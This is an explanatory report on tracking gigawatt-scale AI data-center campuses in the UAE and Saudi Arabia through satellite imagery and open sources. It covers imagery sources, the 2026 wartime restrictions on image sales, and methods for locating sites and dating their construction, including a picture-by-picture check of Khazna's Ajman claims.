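# Observing gigawatt-scale Gulf AI campuses by satellite and open sources

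## The Gulf campuses and what an outside observer wants to know

An AI campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site, built mainly to house AI chips, along with their power and cooling equipment. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are planning campuses that would draw gigawatts of electricity. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers announce these projects years ahead and in round numbers, then complete them in stages, so the announced figure is a poor guide to what has been built. Outside observers therefore use satellite images and open-source intelligence, which is the analysis of public or purchasable material such as commercial images, company statements and tenders.

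### The sites in December 2026

The biggest project in the UAE is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the presidents of the two countries unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it is to have 5 GW of data-center capacity on 10 square miles (about 26 square kilometers). The Emirati AI company G42 is building it, several US companies will help operate it, and the power is to come from nuclear, solar and gas plants. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, as Zanon (2026) noted in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

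Stargate UAE, inside the campus, is a 1 GW cluster that OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced with G42. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is building it in five phases. In October 2025, Khazna's chief executive was aiming to complete all five within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. The first phase is 200 MW, or 4% of the campus's 5 GW. Khazna announced on December 8, 2026 that it had finished the two buildings for this phase, as Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus*. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, which also covered the announcement, the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test power and cooling before handover, and crews are mobilizing for the next phase.

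Finished buildings can be empty. Winston Ma, an investor and New York University professor, warned in September 2026 that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf projects could end up as "high-tech real estate without servers". He was quoted in a Bloomberg story that Al-Eqtisadiah ran in Arabic as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). According to the same story, work in Abu Dhabi had continued through the war with Iran, and Khazna reported no drop in customer demand. The campus has also reportedly stopped using the name "Stargate" for its first phase, so searches for that name may miss relevant documents.

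Khazna's other relevant site is a 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman, which it announced in October 2024 in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024). The company first expected to have it operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives both dates and includes an imagery analyst's comparison of Khazna's announcements with pictures of the site. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, less than three weeks after a picture showed parts of the foundations still missing. This discrepancy is a reason to treat this December's milestones as only probable until someone checks them against images. According to Nagraj, the Ajman data center was close to delivery on December 8.

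Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, plans more than 6 GW of capacity in the kingdom, of which 6 GW would be on a single campus in the Al-Saad area of Riyadh. In May 2026, MEED Projects' *Humain*, an entry in a construction-industry database, listed the campus on a 24-square-kilometer site with zero progress and completion in November 2029. Humain has since chosen a contractor for the site's infrastructure, on terms that involve the contractor early (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)). A good test of Humain's intentions is the data center at Al-Saad that it put out to tender in October. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describes a 100 MW project worth about $1 billion, with an option to double it.

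Construction is further along at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, where Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In August 2025, Humain was also building sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each with up to 100 MW and due to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). It is unclear whether they opened.

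| Site | Buildings finished | Under construction | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 200 MW, commissioning just starting | Next phase mobilizing | The rest of the 5 GW |
| Khazna, Ajman | None confirmed | 100 MW, close to delivery | None |
| Humain, Al-Saad, Riyadh | None | None confirmed | 6 GW, of which 100 MW is out to tender |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | None | First 100 MW | About 1.4 GW |
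| Humain's first sites, Riyadh and Dammam | Unclear | Up to 100 MW each in August 2025 | None |

It would be a mistake to add other published Humain figures to the table, because the same megawatt can appear in both a building contract and a chip deal. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reports that a contractor's order grew from 50 MW to 250 MW in August 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain agreed with Nvidia in October on another 84 MW of AI computing. Funding is also uncertain. Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking billions from outside investors, and Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, expected trouble with the order of the projects and with finding customers.

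### The parts of a campus

An observer can identify the main parts of a campus by following the electricity. High-voltage lines carry it to a substation, where transformers step it down to a voltage the site can use. A switchyard looks similar from above but only reroutes power, so it usually has no visible transformers. Power goes from the substation to the data halls, which hold the racks of servers. These are normally the largest buildings on the site, with flat, pale roofs. A warehouse can have the same outline, so the Federation of American Scientists recommends looking at the building's edges. A big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

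Some campuses have their own main power plant, often a row of gas turbines with round exhaust stacks. Others get all their power from plants many miles away. Nearly all have backup generators, usually diesel, that start if the main supply fails. These stand close to the halls in long rows of thin boxes. In hot, dry countries such as those in the Gulf, developers may put the substation indoors to control its temperature, so an analyst who has learned from American sites may look for an open gravel lot that isn't there.

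The last part is cooling. Chillers take heat out of the liquid or air that circulates through the halls. Air-cooled chillers blow the heat straight into the outside air through many small fans. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors and pass the heat to cooling towers, which have fewer and much larger fans on top.

Cooling takes up so much room because nearly all the electricity that goes into a data center comes out as heat. An aluminum smelter stores part of its energy in the metal, and a pump stores some by raising water, but a computer's output stores almost none. Transistors produce heat when they switch, wiring produces more through its resistance, and the air that the fans push warms slightly as it slows down. The signals that leave through optical fiber carry a negligible amount of energy. So a hall that draws 100 MW has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs,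 as much as 50,000 two-kilowatt room heaters produce. Although a roof can hide the chips, the operator has to release this heat outdoors.

### Measures of size

IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment use, excluding cooling and other overheads. Peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE, is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. If a campus can draw 130 MW and its IT equipment accounts for 100 MW, its peak PUE is 1.3. Peak PUE reflects the full cooling capacity, which engineers have to size for the hottest afternoon, whereas the more familiar PUE is an average over the year.

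Announcements often don't say whether a power figure covers only IT equipment or the whole site. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* specified that Ajman's 100 MW is IT capacity. It is divided among 20 data halls of 5 MW each, according to Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*. The Department of Commerce described the Abu Dhabi campus only as having 5 GW of "capacity for AI data centers". At an assumed peak PUE of 1.3, the campus would need 6.5 GW in total if the 5 GW is IT power, and the servers would get about 3.85 GW if it is total power. The difference in IT power, 1.15 GW, is more than the whole of Stargate UAE.

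Power is only a stand-in for computing capacity, which analysts state in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A thousand chips, each twice as fast as an H100, count as 2,000 H100e. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, a 100 MW hall can have very different computing capacity depending on the year the operator fills it.

The computing is either training, which produces or changes an AI model, or inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. Both can use the same chips in the same hall.

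### Three kinds of image

Optical imagery, the familiar kind of satellite picture, records reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Radar imagery comes from synthetic aperture radar, in which the satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, and it shows shape and surface texture but not color. Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which analysts use to estimate temperature.

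Resolution is the ground distance that one pixel covers, and halving that distance quadruples the number of pixels covering a site. The Ajman facility, at about 100,000 square meters, covers about 1,000 pixels at 10 m resolution, 400,000 at 50 cm, and more than a million at 30 cm.

| Resolution | What an optical image can show at a data-center site |
|---|---|
| 10 m | Cleared ground, the outline of the site, new roads as dark lines, a large roof going on |
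| 50 cm | Data halls, substations and their larger equipment, rows of backup generators, the big fans on cooling towers |
| 30 cm | The same with sharper edges; the small fans on air-cooled chillers are at the limit and may need a still finer image |

The European Space Agency provides free 10 m images from its Sentinel-2 satellites. One of Ajman from October 14, 2024 shows both the use and the limits of that resolution. The Federation of American Scientists could make out the site's perimeter and a dark line inside it, which was enough to confirm that work had begun when Khazna announced it the next day. Only a sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

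Thermal images are much coarser. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m, unusually fine for a thermal satellite. Each pixel is still bigger than most fans, so an observer can at best see a warm roof or a warm bank of chillers.

### Who is watching, and for what

States with reconnaissance satellites have reason to observe these sites from outside, as do researchers and journalists who buy commercial images or use free ones. Arms-control treaties call the states' tools "national technical means", a term that covers whatever a state can use to check an agreement without the other side's permission. Among the researchers, Epoch AI publishes annotated images of large US data centers, and the firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar analysis to companies. Researchers and journalists can publish their evidence, which intelligence agencies rarely do.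 But they depend on what image companies are willing to sell, and the war restricted sales of Gulf images in 2026.

If several governments agreed to cap the computing used in any one training run, each would want to know how much computing the others could bring together. A site's capacity in H100e, multiplied by the length of a run, limits what it could train. If the governments agreed to declare every data center above a certain size, someone would have to check the declarations against what is on the ground and search for undeclared sites, meaning data centers that a party should have reported but did not. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has its own team of satellite analysts for nuclear safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists wants future AI agreements to use imagery in the same way, as one method among several. It considers imagery most useful for less transparent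 countries, among which it counts Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are a weak tool for tracking computing power because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type and their power consumption from them. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that optical images don't show chips, but replies that they show buildings, substations and cooling equipment, which is enough to check construction claims and roughly estimate capacity. The two sides disagree more about how much information an agreement would require than about what the images show, and the information required depends on which of five questions one is asking.

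1. Does the site exist? For Al-Saad in Riyadh the paper trail was, until recently, all there was.
2. How large is it? Land area is a bad guide. Ajman fits 100 MW on a tenth of a square kilometer, while the Abu Dhabi plan, which includes a science park, works out at about 19 MW for the same area.
3. Is it running? A completed hall changes little from one picture to the next, and cars in the parking lot show only that staff have come to work.
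4. What is it computing? The Department of Commerce presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a place from which to offer fast services to people within 3,200 km, which suggests inference, but nothing about the buildings would prevent training. The customer can be obscure as well: 50 MW of Humain's October deal with Nvidia is for a US company that Humain has not named.
5. Are there others? New projects keep appearing. In December 2026 a company called Centix Global AI signed a framework agreement for a 200 MW campus in Al-Ain, which became public through MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026). A developer that wanted secrecy would publish nothing, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could pick out even a very large data center without knowing where to look. The search would get harder if the UAE went through with the idea, which it has considered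 because of the war, of spreading its largest campus over several places.

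## Getting images of the Gulf

An outsider can download free pictures of a Gulf campus from public satellite programs, buy existing pictures from a company's archive, or pay a company to take a new one. The free pictures are coarse, and the sharp ones come from a few companies. In 2026, the two best-known American suppliers withheld or restricted theirs because of the war with Iran.

### Free pictures, archives and new orders

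The most useful free images come from Sentinel-2, the source of the 10 m image that confirmed work had begun at Ajman. Its satellites pass over a site in the Gulf about every five days, always in mid-morning, so images taken a few weeks apart have similar shadows and changes on the ground are easier to see. Images from the American Landsat program are coarser, at 30 m (15 m in black and white), and less frequent, at one every eight days. The Ajman facility covers only about 110 of Landsat's 30 m pixels, which show little more than that something is there. But Landsat's archive goes back to 1972, so it can show what a plot looked like long before anyone built on it. The Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and asked NASA to study handing the work to companies, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article on this year's restrictions.

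Planet Labs of San Francisco has the most frequent coverage of any company. Its more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Most of those daily pictures have a resolution of 3 to 4 m, so they can show when a roof was built but are poor for counting chillers. The American company Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Europe's Airbus sell images with a resolution as fine as 30 cm.

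Satellite companies' archives of sharp images are patchy because these satellites mostly photograph what customers have ordered. An empty stretch of desert may have one picture from three years ago and nothing since. Some archive images are free to view in Google Earth Pro, but viewers can't choose when they were taken. The Federation of American Scientists found a sharp Airbus picture of a Dubai data center from July 2025 there. Anyone who needs a picture from a particular week has to order a new one. The customer supplies the coordinates, a range of dates and the maximum cloud cover, and the company points a satellite at the site on a suitable pass.

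The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial image prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the area, resolution and supplier. One image of the whole 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi would cost about $390 at $15 per square kilometer, or $7,800 at $300. The lower figure is consistent with CJR's report that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. A monthly series would cost about $4,700 to $94,000 a year. A small research group could afford the low end of that range but probably not the high end.

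| Source | Resolution | How often | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat, optical | 30 m (15 m in black and white) | Every 8 days | Free |
| Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | About every 5 days | Free |
| Sentinel-1, radar | About 20 m | Every 6 to 12 days | Free |
| Planet's daily fleet, optical | 3 to 4 m | About once a day | Usually by subscription |
| Commercial archive, optical | 30 to 50 cm | Whenever somebody ordered a picture | Toward the lower end of $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer |
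| New order, optical | 30 to 50 cm | Often within days, if the supplier accepts the order | Toward the upper end of the same range |

### Clear skies, and what radar adds

The frequencies in the table include passes when cloud hides the site from optical satellites. This happens less often in the Gulf because of its desert climate. If, for illustration, 80% of passes over a Gulf site and 30% of those over a site in northern Europe were clear, Sentinel-2's 73 passes a year would give about 58 usable pictures of the first and 22 of the second. The difference matters most for dating a construction step to within a week or two. Dust and summer haze still spoil some pictures, and a pale roof stands out less on pale sand than it would in a green field.

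Radar avoids both problems. The satellite sends its pulses down at an angle, and flat sand reflects most of the energy away from it, so bare desert looks dark. Steel frames and the corners between walls and ground send much more back and look bright. A half-finished building that is hard to see in an optical image can therefore be obvious in a radar image. But radar images take more training to read, because they are grainy and tall objects appear to lean toward the satellite.

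The free radar images come from Europe's Sentinel-1. During the war, the open-source research group Bellingcat used a tool based on its data to find damage across Iran and the Gulf. The tool is meant to detect collapsed buildings, but comparing radar images over time can also reveal new construction. Commercial radar is far sharper. The Finnish company Iceye has designed its next satellite for a resolution as fine as 11 cm, according to Jewett's *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (2026).

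### How access closed

The war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by attacking Israel and US bases in Gulf states. On March 2, CNN published satellite images of the operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had released details of the strike.

Four days later, Planet began holding back all new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours. The delay did not yet apply to Iran, and Planet described it as a temporary measure to protect allied personnel and civilians, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). Planet told customers on March 9 that it was extending the delay to 14 days and adding Iran and nearby allied bases, CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* reported. A spokesperson said no government had required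 the change and that "it is Planet's decision," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

On April 4, Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, this time at the US government's request. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the hold covered images taken since March 9 and that the company expected it to last until the conflict ended. Planet would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. The restricted area included all the Gulf states, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*, so it presumably included every Emirati and Saudi campus.

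Vantor had its own controls, which may matter more for counting chillers because its images are so sharp. In wartime it can limit who may order new images or buy existing ones of places where US and allied forces are operating or that an enemy is actively targeting. The second condition could apply to a data center with no military base nearby. Vantor initially exempted its program for journalists from any delay, but CJR reports that its one-off releases of Gulf images to the media stopped in March.

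The two companies give different accounts of the government's role. Planet told customers in an April email that Washington had asked all imagery providers to withhold images. Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. Officials may have thought Vantor's existing controls were enough, but that is a guess.

The government could have ordered companies to withhold images. Since 1992, every US satellite-imaging company has needed a federal license that lets the government do this for national security, a power the industry calls "shutter control". No administration has ever formally invoked it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. A 2020 revision of the rules requires restrictions to cover the "smallest area" for the "shortest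 period necessary", but it isn't clear that a voluntary request has to meet that standard.

Companies have commercial reasons to agree to such requests. US defense and intelligence agencies provide up to 59% of some operators' revenue, according to a New York Times investigation that MigNews summarized in Russian in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026).

### What a buyer can get in December 2026

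Accounts of current access to satellite images seem to conflict. On July 5, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored access to its Middle East images. In late August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described a problem over Iran and Gaza. On November 11, the New York Times published an opinion video, Ballinger and Toombs' *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (2026), in which Ollie Ballinger, an open-source researcher, spoke of "a blackout".

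The video conflicts less with the July report than its title suggests. Ballinger was describing "much of this year", and Planet had partially restored access by the time the piece was ready, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), published on December 2, attributes its account to the New York Times in the present tense, which suggests a second story. But it includes the same worry about Iranian targeting, the same request from Congress and the same former official commenting on China as the November video. It is probably a late retelling of the video and is weak evidence of a new clampdown.

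The best evidence about current sales comes from Apollo Mapping, which resells images from several suppliers. On October 6, it told customers that "no-go security zones" had blocked high-resolution orders over the Middle East for six months, along with some places in Europe and North America. The zones had since "shrunk significantly", according to its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*. The press is also publishing new Planet images of the Gulf. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) includes one of a Saudi airport taken on September 18, although Planet may have released it under its case-by-case rule.

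The blackout has probably ended for much of the Gulf but continues in zones whose boundaries are unclear. Customers can send Apollo Mapping the area they want, and the company will check whether it can deliver images. This is a practical way to find out whether images of the campuses in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are available. A refusal would reveal little about the campus, since it could be due to a restricted zone around a nearby air base.

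The months of withholding may leave a permanent gap in the record. Planet's fleet photographs most land routinely, so its archive could cover the spring of 2026 if the company released everything it took. Vantor's satellites take pictures to order, so if the company turned away customers who would have ordered a picture of a building site in May, there may be no sharp picture from that month to release.

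### What still worked

Sentinel-2 kept supplying images through the war. It would have passed over a site in the Gulf about 23 times between March 9 and July 5, enough to track the outline of a new building but not the equipment around it.

The Washington Post used these coarse pictures to check sharper satellite images of damage to US bases, which Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Reporters worked out the locations shown in 128 of the Iranian images and checked 109 against Sentinel-2, according to Kelevitch's *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026), an opinion article in The Space Review. They also laid the Iranian images over the most recent sharp Planet pictures they could get, to see whether the buildings matched and what had changed. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment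 damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. A separate search of older Planet images found ten damaged structures missing from the Iranian set.

The same method could work on a picture of a campus released by its developer or a government. Sentinel-2 would show whether the halls were there on that date. It couldn't confirm a row of chillers, because a forger could add or remove objects smaller than a pixel with little risk of being caught. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have given the team more precision and full confidence that the Iranian pictures were legitimate.

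Buyers could also go to suppliers outside the United States. Journalists turned to Airbus and to resellers such as Soar in Australia, SI Imaging Services in South Korea and Up42 in Berlin. Airbus would not discuss its policy on images of the region.

Chinese companies were another source. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that once American firms had stopped, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. But on May 8 the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran. One of them, MizarVision, had been publishing pictures of US military activity. Such sanctions would generally stop an American research group from buying from those firms, and anyone citing their images in a dispute over a Gulf campus would have to show that the pictures were authentic.

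European images have their own restrictions. Kelevitch writes that by July 13 the European Union had shown it was willing to delay images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal diplomatic request (a démarche) from Washington. That claim rests on a single opinion article, but Bellingcat has since reported a similar restriction elsewhere, finding that free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank appear to come out 24 hours late (Williams 2026, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*). A day's delay hardly matters to someone watching a building site, but it shows that the most dependable free source is also subject to political decisions.

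### The dispute over withholding

US officials and members of Congress feared that Iran would use commercial satellite images to target American forces. Such images can now arrive quickly enough to be useful against aircraft or ships that stay in place for an hour. At a company event in January, Vantor had a 30 cm resolution image of the venue ready to view 13 minutes after taking it, according to Werner's *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (2026). Iran may also have had foreign help. MigNews mentions reports that data from foreign satellites contributed to deadly strikes on US bases in the Gulf.

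Those satellites were not necessarily American, and according to CJR there is no evidence that Iranian forces used images from any US company. Iran has its own satellite images, and several news organizations have reported that it got targeting data from Russia and images from China. O'Connell objects that because an enemy can buy images elsewhere, the restrictions mainly cut off journalists and aid groups. Other experts have warned that the restrictions could make American firms less competitive against Chinese rivals, according to Abdel-Ghani.

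Some critics doubt the stated motive. Early in the war, satellite images helped show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the satellite nonprofit Common Space, thinks the aim was to restrict the public's view of the war. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepts that companies shouldn't help an enemy choose targets, and he welcomed Planet's openness about what it was doing. But he told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem", and he wasn't sure that an indefinite hold did.

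Lair's argument is especially strong for data centers. A campus doesn't move, so an attacker can aim at it with a picture from last year. A new picture mainly helps the attacker see what the last strike hit, and it is much less useful for that after two weeks. Someone tracking two years of construction loses almost nothing by waiting two weeks, but an indefinite hold can hide an entire phase of the work. If governments want to protect Gulf campuses from attack and still let outsiders check them, a fixed delay is the obvious compromise.

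The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. The plan could give officials more control over what those companies sell.

### Who can still see when sales stop

A state with its own reconnaissance satellites can keep watching when companies stop selling images. The United States could photograph Abu Dhabi with government satellites throughout the spring, and the April request concerned what companies distributed to others. Researchers, journalists and governments without good satellites had to use low-resolution images or find another seller. Because open-source intelligence narrows the gap between well-resourced actors and everyone else, as CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* points out, withholding images widens it again.

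The UAE now has its own high-resolution radar satellites. Space42, an Emirati company, operates five Foresight satellites with a resolution of 25 cm. The newest three entered full operation on June 9, 2026, and the company plans to complete the constellation in 2027. The UAE decides where the satellites point, so Washington can't cut off its access to the images. Kelevitch cautions that this independence is incomplete, because Space42 makes the satellites in partnership with Iceye and so depends on Finnish export policy.

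Saudi Arabia is much less well equipped. Its two dedicated Earth-observation satellites were launched in 2018, and the space company its Public Investment Fund founded in 2024 has nothing comparable to Foresight in orbit. In August 2026 the kingdom signed a defense pact with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have military imaging satellites, but it would depend on them to share the images. If the two Gulf states joined an agreement on AI computing, the UAE could inspect Humain's building sites from orbit on its own authority, while Saudi Arabia would need images from someone else to inspect sites in Abu Dhabi.

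An international agreement would therefore be hardest for third countries and the public to check. Some arms-control treaties forbid a party to interfere with another's satellites, but a company can decline to sell a picture without interfering with any satellite. The United States has an interest in what the pictures show, since American companies are to help operate the Abu Dhabi campus. If it vouched for the campus while sharp commercial images were unavailable, a country without satellites would have little means of checking. Photographs from the ground would be a poor substitute, because Gulf governments detained dozens of people this year while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks.

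Buying from suppliers in several countries would reduce the risk, although the European delays suggest that Washington can influence foreign companies too. Greer's Common Space has a more ambitious plan to launch a satellite for humanitarian and journalistic use that no government could switch off. Common Space still has to find a jurisdiction outside US control, work out how to prevent misuse, and raise the money to build and launch the satellite.

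## Finding a campus and dating its construction

Observers need to know where to look before they can use images, so nearly every search starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fullest public account of the procedure, describes how the research group builds its database of AI data centers. Epoch AI first learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts. It then narrows the area, looks for construction in free images, and gets sharper images of likely sites.

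### From an announcement to a plot of land

Epoch AI began one search after The New York Times alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Its researchers read that some of them were in Madison County, scanned images of the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched one in Indiana that the researchers already knew was Amazon's, which confirmed that this site was Amazon's too.

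The observer starts with free images to make a short list of plots, and only then buys sharp ones, because sharp images of a large area are expensive. The emirate of Abu Dhabi covers about 67,000 square kilometers, compared with about 1,900 for Madison County. Even at the lowest commercial price, one set of sharp images of the whole emirate would cost about $1 million, compared with a few hundred dollars for the planned campus alone.

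Cleared land is probably harder to notice in the Gulf than in Mississippi. In Mississippi, bulldozers strip off green vegetation and expose brown soil, but most of Abu Dhabi is already bare, so an observer has to rely on straight edges, new roads and eventually pale roofs. The Gulf also has many building sites, most of them unrelated to computing.

If the pictures don't show exactly where a site is, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for documents that give a more precise address. The group also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

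The same procedure would work for Humain's planned campus in Riyadh. Construction-industry listings already give the site's size and district, Al-Saad, and Humain's October tender provides a starting date for the search. An observer could compare each new Sentinel-2 image of the district with one from before the tender, then order a high-resolution image when a cleared rectangle appears.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

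Epoch AI identifies data centers by looking for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Any one of these can be misleading on its own, because factories also have cooling equipment and a substation may serve a neighboring town. A large pale building with all three is very likely a data center.

The substation differs most in the Gulf, where it may be indoors. Northwest of the Ajman data center, for example, the local water and electricity utility has its power station in a rectangular building with a white roof, which could pass for a small data hall from above. Covered substations are also common in China, where Epoch AI looks for the cables coming out of them. This doesn't work at sites that run their cables underground.

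The Federation of American Scientists warns that power equipment next to a data hall can be unrelated to it, so even a correctly identified substation may serve somebody else. In Ajman, the power station was there before Khazna's data hall. However, the utility's chief executive attended Khazna's announcement of the project, according to Zawya, which is consistent with the utility supplying the site.

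Cooling equipment may be harder to see in the Gulf, even though the hot climate calls for more cooling. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water, which is scarce in a desert, and this favors air-cooled chillers, whose fans are much smaller and less visible. This is an expectation based on the region's climate and has not been confirmed at its campuses. Epoch AI lists the cooling type at Stargate UAE as unknown. Ajman will use liquid cooling, according to Data Center Dynamics, but that term usually describes how heat leaves the chips, and the campus must still release that heat outdoors.

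Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a building of this type can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Backup generators should vary least from country to country because they are mostly factory-built units. They have no fans on top, which distinguishes them from chillers, and sometimes each has an exhaust stack sticking up.

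The war could change how this equipment looks. The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and putting some facilities underground, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Extra generators and chillers would make a data center easier to recognize, but covering them with concrete would make it harder. Reuters' sources expected the first phase in Abu Dhabi to go ahead with some protective changes, so analysts comparing it with American sites may see structures those sites don't have.

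### What each stage looks like

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages. For each, the table adds what an observer could expect to see from above and whether a free Sentinel-2 image would be enough.

| Stage | Appearance from above | Visible at 10 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Leveled ground, fenced yards, vehicles, storage containers | Yes, if the area is large |
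| Data hall planning | The outline of the site or building, and the first roads | Partly |
| Foundation work | A dark base layer, then pale concrete slabs over it | As a change of color |
| Steel framing | Thin metal lines above the slabs, with cranes nearby | Rarely |
| Roofing | A large pale or white surface spreading across the frame | Yes |
| Cladding | Little change from directly overhead; walls show in slanted images | No |
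| Ventilation, substations and cooling | Rows of boxes beside the hall or on its roof | No |
| Commissioning | Almost nothing new | No |

Roofing is the easiest construction stage to spot. An April 2026 image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* shows a bright white roof going onto the first building of a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. The developer had promised that building for late 2026.

Foundations and steel are worth a paid image because they can show details that the roof will later hide. The Federation of American Scientists thinks an analyst could estimate the number of server rows from the layout on the slab, and from that roughly estimate capacity. The opportunity lasts only a few months, and later images can't replace a sharp one taken in that time.

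An analyst dates a construction stage by finding the last image without it and the first image with it. The stage began between the two, so the gap between images sets the uncertainty. Sentinel-2's five-day schedule can narrow that gap to about a week for a roof, but analysts need sharper images to identify chillers, and those may be months apart.

One building on a campus can be running while the next is still being excavated, so an analyst has to keep a separate record for each. Work can also stop, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a cleared plot will have a data center on it two years later.

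### Ajman, picture by picture

The Federation of American Scientists tracked the Ajman site through eight images, six sharp ones from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2. The earliest, from May 3, 2024, shows two fenced construction yards with materials and vehicles, some white storage units, and a housing development under construction immediately to the east. Khazna had not yet announced anything, and the image gave no reason to suspect that the site would house AI chips.

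The next image, taken by Sentinel-2 on October 14, shows an outline and disturbed ground, which supports the announcement Khazna made a day later. The outline appeared during the 164 days between this image and the previous one. Sentinel-2 would have passed over about 32 times in that period, so its free images could probably narrow the date.

Khazna claimed on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows large stretches of bare ground on the eastern side, where the foundations should have been. Eighteen days would have been very little time to pour the remaining foundations and erect the steel.

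That image predates Khazna's claim, so on its own it leaves a small chance that the claim was true. Later images rule that out. On May 28 and June 10, workers were laying pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark layer that was probably asphalt or a waterproof membrane. Thin metal supports stood on part of the foundation and were nearing completion only around August 22, four months after the announcement. Even then, the easternmost part of the hall had no visible steel over its foundation.

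Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. A developer could, for instance, count steel that has been made but not yet put up. But a reader of the announcement would have pictured a standing frame, and there wasn't one. It helps to work out what a milestone should look like from above before accepting it.

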